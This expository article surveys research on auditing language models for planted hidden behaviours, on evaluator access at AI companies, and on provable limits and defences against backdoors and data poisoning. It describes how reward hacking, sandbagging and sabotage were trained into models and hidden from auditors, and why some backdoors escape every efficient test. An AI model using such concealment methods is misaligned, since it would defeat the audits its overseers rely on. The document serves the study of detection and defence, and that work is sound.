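In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model, and a second group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it with a limited set of tools. The organisers can vary the tools to estimate how much each kind of access helps.

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader without doing what the grader is supposed to reward. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

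One game with four teams can't show how much access matters. Teams differ in skill as well as in tools, and a team with neither the weights nor the training data could fail for lack of either. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that such games are also hard to repeat, because human auditors know the answer after playing once and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. They used AI agents as auditors instead, since an agent can start afresh each time.

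### Planting hidden behaviour in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to compare tools across many models. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Documents.** Following Marks and colleagues, they fine-tuned the model on documents that describe the behaviour. They generated 40,000 reports of fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown it. When a prompt then tells the trained model that it is PRISM-4, it behaves as the documents describe.
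- **Demonstrations.** They fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

At this point, questioning the models often drew out a confession of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that did this, rewrote the replies to remove the confession, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. A stronger version of this training also penalised the original confessions. The team made 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them.

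The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the suspect model and had one extra tool in most tests. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it reads or controls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
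| None | Prompts and answers | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The raw prompt | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The raw prompt | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The raw prompt | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | Prompts and answers | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

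Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues plain text outside any conversation. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool.

### Tools that read activations

Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations, and none of them did as well overall as the three tools with a helper. They were most useful on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on demonstrations and given the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for demonstrations. Each of the four groups has 14 models, so the average effect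 across all 56 is close to zero.

This doesn't show that access to the weights is useless. Most of the best query tools' advantage seems to come from the helper, because the same tools did no better than ordinary chat without it. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. It also struggled to interpret what the activation tools found. In a model that cheats on impossible coding tasks by hardcoding the test answers, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming problems. A better investigator might have followed that clue, but this one went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

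In other cases, access to activations did help. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific legislation. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. It did so in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and in 15 with helper-assisted prefilling.

Like BAIT and Microsoft's scanner, the best query tools need control over the raw prompt, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give.

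None of the tools searched the training data, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much data access helps auditors. On these models, it would probably have made the task too easy. Half the conversations used to train the demonstration models show the planted behaviour, so an auditor who read ten at random would see about five examples. Finding 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would be much harder.

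### Behaviour that appears only in some conversations

Most of the planted behaviours are easier to find than a backdoor because they affect many ordinary answers. The closest to a backdoor was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour with chat alone, and no activation tool helped. With helper-assisted user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration model, both with the weaker concealment training. When the suspect model wrote messages in the user's place, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. Self-feeding and Microsoft's scanner also rely on a model's tendency to reproduce training text.

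A random password would be harder to guess from such clues. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. One team of three or four people then had to tell two of these models from three harmless ones, and it had more access in the second phase of the game than in the first.

| | First phase | Second phase |
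|---|---|---|
| Methods | Reading answers, prompting and probing activations | Training the models as well |
| Time limit | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Both results are worse than the 2.5 correct answers that coin tosses would give on average. In the first phase, the team missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Probes on the activations correctly pointed to deception in one model but also produced false alarms. In the second phase, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. This exposed the one that the team had missed, but the training sometimes improved harmless models too.

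The improvement from one to two can't be credited to training access alone, because the team also had 80 more hours with models it already knew. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting a practice game, and one team are too few to estimate detection rates.

Training access would also be less useful against a backdoor, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered input to train on. Taylor and colleagues' team, by contrast, knew which tests to suspect and could supply a correct answer.

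Investigators who can see only a model's behaviour can do well when the model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic examined three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An automated agent first tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Within two hours, the researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur, because it lost the clearest evidence when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade the audit, and some of the models stated their intentions.

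### Are queries enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. A model accepts too many inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Queries can reveal failures, but a finite number of them can't rule failures out without further assumptions.

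As an alternative, Casper and colleagues propose combining two kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor inspect and fine-tune the model, while "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built it, including code, documentation, internal test results and training data. In their account, an auditor can examine the training data only with outside-the-box access, so having all the model's weights would not be enough. They mention examining this data as a way to investigate poisoning, especially in models trained on text from the internet.

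*AuditBench* weakens one step of this argument. Access to activations allows more tests, but an auditor won't necessarily find more problems with them. The paper doesn't contradict the argument about data, because its investigator had no access to data. Taylor and colleagues' results somewhat support the case for fine-tuning access, although their team still misclassified most of the models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with queries because they test the system that people actually use, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. But it presents query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For detecting poisoning, that minimum is clearly too low if the trigger is secret and the training data is available to search.

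### Leaks and trade secrets

Developers worry that auditors could leak a model or reveal how it was built. Casper and colleagues take this seriously, since a leaked model could be misused, but they think safeguards can reduce the risk to about the level that employees already pose. An auditor could run tests through an interface that never releases the weights. The developer could also give the auditor mock versions of the model and data for writing tests, then run those tests on the real ones. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites.

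The mock-data approach could suit a search for poison. An auditor could write a filter for repeated phrases, have the developer run it on the full corpus, and see only the flagged documents. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to run the filter on all the data.

In negotiations during 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside the companies could take information to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These precautions don't settle what evaluators may publish, because judging a model's risks can require information that a company regards as a trade secret.

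### What evaluators received in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access too. Both companies said evaluators should control their own findings.

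Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six-person team has company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead describes these as subjects that Anthropic can redact from METR's reports, which would be a much smaller restriction.

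None of these accounts mentions whether METR can search Anthropic's training data. Anthropic cites "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material that it can't publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access to its information instead. That access may include the training data, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly promise that it does.

Access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR published its first results under this arrangement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which METR was allowed to disclose had happened.

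OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. According to the terms quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive resources "based on what each evaluation needs", which can include model checkpoints, source code and "training and evaluation data". The individual agreements are narrower, and the blogger thezvi reproduces much of their wording in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

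| Assessor at OpenAI | Main task | Training data mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | "Relevant training data" |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large reinforcement learning run | The model's recorded attempts at tasks in that run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, apart from "supporting model behavior data" |
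| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs from the model's internals | None |

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI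 responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Finding poisoned data is not the stated aim of any of the four assessments. Apollo comes closest to having the necessary access, but the "relevant" data may leave out the poison, since a company that doesn't know about an attack can't tell which documents are relevant to it. METR's records could show a backdoor only if its trigger came up during that training run, and they wouldn't include the pretraining text where an attacker might have planted the backdoor.

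## What has been proved about detection and training control

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean, or the tests may have been too weak. For some kinds of access, researchers have proved that no practical test would have been strong enough. But the attackers in these proofs train the model themselves, which limits what the proofs imply about poisoned data.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

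*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The bank's tests would almost certainly miss the backdoor.

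To define "undetectable", they compare an honest training procedure with the attacker's. A tester receives a model from one of the two and has to work out which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester, this difference is negligible:

P(tester flags a backdoored model) − P(tester flags an honest model)

"Efficient" means the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a security setting that works like the length of a key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*.

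The broadest result applies to testers who can only send queries. If one-way functions exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to a model trained by any procedure, and no efficient tester can find even one input for which the backdoored model and the original give different answers. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Seeing inputs that others have altered to trigger the backdoor doesn't help an outsider create a new one.

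Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who has the weights may be able to see that this kind of model contains something odd. But without the key, the tester still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor. A scanner that tries to recover the trigger would therefore fail, while one that looks for unusual structure might succeed.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for two simple kinds of network, inspecting the weights doesn't help detect a backdoor. Both have one hidden layer whose weights keep their random starting values, so training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker runs the unmodified training algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who can see the weights, the training data and those random numbers can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained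 one. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would fail here, and so would a search of the training data, which contains no poison.

One weakness of these backdoors is that an outsider with a single altered input may be able to activate them on other inputs. The proof also doesn't cover modern networks, which train all their layers by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

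Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove every backdoor, though. An attacker can provably rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it behaves as before but gradient descent never changes it. A defender who fine-tuned this network would at least notice that the fine-tuning had no effect.

### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result about weights to any training procedure, provided the trainer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

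The proof needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which is a stronger assumption. Indistinguishability obfuscation means that if two programs have the same size and always give the same output, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021, cryptographers found a way to build it from well-studied assumptions.

| Training procedure | What the tester sees | What the proof assumes |
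|---|---|---|
| Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (a layer of cosine units with random weights) | Weights, training data and random numbers | Certain problems about lattices, also used in encryption, are hard |
| One random layer of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero | Weights, training data and random numbers | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network is hard |
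| Any, followed by obfuscation | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The last row applies only where honest trainers also obfuscate their models. Developers who publish open weights don't normally do this, so an obfuscated model would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Their version for language models also assumes a method of hiding a message in ordinary text.

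### What changes when the attacker can only add data

In all four rows, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Someone who slips documents into a training set controls neither. They have to rely on an honest training procedure to create the backdoor, and the trainer receives every poisoned example. The theorems therefore don't show that poisoned data is undetectable to an honest trainer.

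The theorem about queries shows that a tester without the key can't find an input that sets off the backdoor. A trainer with poisoned data usually has hundreds of such inputs, because the poisoned examples contain the trigger. Finding 250 poisoned examples among a billion documents is hard, but a computer can search that many documents, whereas it can't try all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ values of a 256-bit key.

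This doesn't prove that a trainer can always find the poison. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted through data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", but their evidence is spectral signatures, a detection method that did badly in several later tests. It is still unknown whether a skilled attacker could hide poison from every practical test.

People who download a model or pay for queries are in a weaker position because they usually can't be sure the trainer was honest. They may find a backdoor, but if the trainer could be the attacker, no set of tests can rule one out.

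### Recognising a triggered input

It may be easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to find one in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary model from some class of models, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
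3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer from the ordinary model on the trigger, but may disagree with it on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the ordinary model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to tell which.

The defender has the complete model, not just its answers. The trigger in the second step must be drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose any trigger could make the two cases look the same. The random draw also makes the game easier for the defender than real life, where attackers choose their own triggers.

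With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if *ε* is far smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, models that label a picture "deer" if its brightness is above some threshold, and "truck" otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. Moving the threshold can give any single picture either label, but no threshold labels the darker of two pictures "deer" and the brighter one "truck".

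To win, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect model, trains a new model on them and checks whether the two models agree on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

Suppose the backdoor affects one input in 10,000 and the VC dimension is 20. If each new model learns from 2,000 inputs, the chance that the backdoor affects any of those inputs is at most 20%. The best learning method for the class has an average error of at most about 20/2,000, or 1%. By Christiano and colleagues' proof, the defender then has at least about a 97% chance of winning with enough votes.

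Rare triggers help the defender here, although rare poison is harder to find in the training data. But a large neural network's VC dimension is at least comparable to its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far less than one input in a billion.

Another obstacle is that the general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that can be learned efficiently. Under the same two assumptions that Kalavasis and colleagues make, they also prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs.

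Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives only about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, all the leaves at least that deep receive, in total, at most one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers usually has to use such a leaf, so the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. This defence examines how the model reached its answer, but Christiano and colleagues have few other examples of defences that do so.

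They also suggest, without proving it, that access to the training process and data might be enough to detect a trigger despite obfuscation. They make this point about models that might learn to behave well only during training. In their obfuscated example, a defender with the original secret key could find the trigger easily.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. It compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods access the suspect model only through queries, though some also use correctly labelled examples.

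The idea comes from research on faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To work out 27 + 58, the user picks a random number, such as 40. The program computes 27 + 40 = 67 and 58 − 40 = 18, and then 67 + 18 = 85. The user gets the sum without asking for 27 + 58 directly. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

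A similar method works for a model if the correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input. To check a suspicious input, the defender chooses two other points on a straight line with it. If the model's answers are 26 at a distance of 8 from the suspicious input and 30 at a distance of 10, the answer rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 10 at the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. The defender does not use the model's answer to the suspicious input, because the attacker may have chosen it.

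The defender chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input. This is an advantage over randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's answers to all inputs near the original.

The proof assumes that the task's correct answers follow a simple pattern. It requires the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples, but it makes no security assumption about the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees.

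The linear method needs very accurate models. In the example above, if the two answers were wrong by 0.5 in opposite directions, the result could be wrong by 4.5. To get an answer within *δ* of the clean one, the basic method needs ordinary answers accurate to *δ*/(20*n*), where *n* is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the model's ordinary answers would have to be about 61,000 times as accurate as the final one. A second version reduces this growth in error if the noise in the correct labels is harmless.

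Goldwasser and colleagues consider their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice. No known simple pattern relates a language model's prompts to correct answers, so a customer who can only query the model can't yet use this approach.

### Outvoting the poison

An honest trainer can also use voting to limit the effect of poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

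1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts. For pictures, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. Train a separate model on each part. Fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Give each new input to all the models and return the class with the most votes. If there is a tie, return the class with the lower number.

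Inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 150 votes for "truck", 60 for "deer" and 40 for other classes. The attacker would have to move 45 votes from "truck" to "deer" to reach a tie at 105 each. The answer therefore survives any 44 insertions or deletions, or 45 if "truck" wins ties. In general, the guaranteed number is

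(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − *t*) / 2, rounded down

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

The trainer doesn't need to know whether the data contains poison, because if the attacker made no more than 44 changes, clean data would have led to the same answer. This also applies to inputs with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting defences protect against backdoors as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

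The method requires control of training but doesn't use activations, losses or gradients. The guarantee holds even if the poisoned examples look exactly like clean ones and the attacker has unlimited computing power. But the method doesn't identify the poison or protect against a dishonest trainer.

This table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half the test pictures still have a correct, guaranteed answer. The last column is the total training time on one graphics card, calculated by multiplying their time per model by the number of models.

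| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

The guarantee is useful for MNIST's simple digits but weak for CIFAR-10, where some backdoor attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Using more models makes it worse, because each one learns from less data. With 1,000 models, each trains on about 50 pictures, and a single model is right only 23% of the time.

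The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures but use only the labels in its own part of the data, much as Dawson and colleagues' models did with different contributors' data. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. This version gives no guarantee against an attacker who also adds a trigger to the pictures.

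*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate only *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If that is true, both voting methods are already close to the limit when they use models that learn from as few examples as possible.

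### Why voting is impractical for large language models

The number of poisoned documents covered by the guarantee can't be more than half the number of models. To guarantee an answer against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, a trainer would need at least 500 models, even if all the models agreed on the answer.

Dividing Souly and colleagues' 260 billion tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each. At their ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train models of 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for a single model. The trainer could instead train 500 full-sized models, each on its own part, with about as much total computation as training one on everything. But each model would see only 0.2% of the text, and answering a request would take 500 times as much computation.

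As with Dawson and colleagues' defence, voting on written answers is harder than voting on labels. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold for every token in the answer. Training would also have to be exactly repeatable, which is difficult on thousands of processors.

A trainer who can do without a guarantee might need far fewer models. If the training data were split into ten parts, each would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 weren't enough to plant the backdoor. An attacker who knew how the trainer assigned documents could put all 250 in one part, but would then control only one of the ten votes. Controlling six could take up to 1,500 documents. This is an extrapolation, since Souly and colleagues didn't test models trained on divided data.

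Fine-tuning suits the method better, because a pretrained model can often learn a task from a few hundred examples. A trainer could divide 10,000 examples among 50 copies of a model, giving each copy 200. Training only a small LoRA adapter for each copy would save storage. If all 50 copies agreed on an answer, that answer would be safe against at least 24 inserted examples. The guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor already in the base model would be in all 50 copies and could make them all give the attacker's answer.
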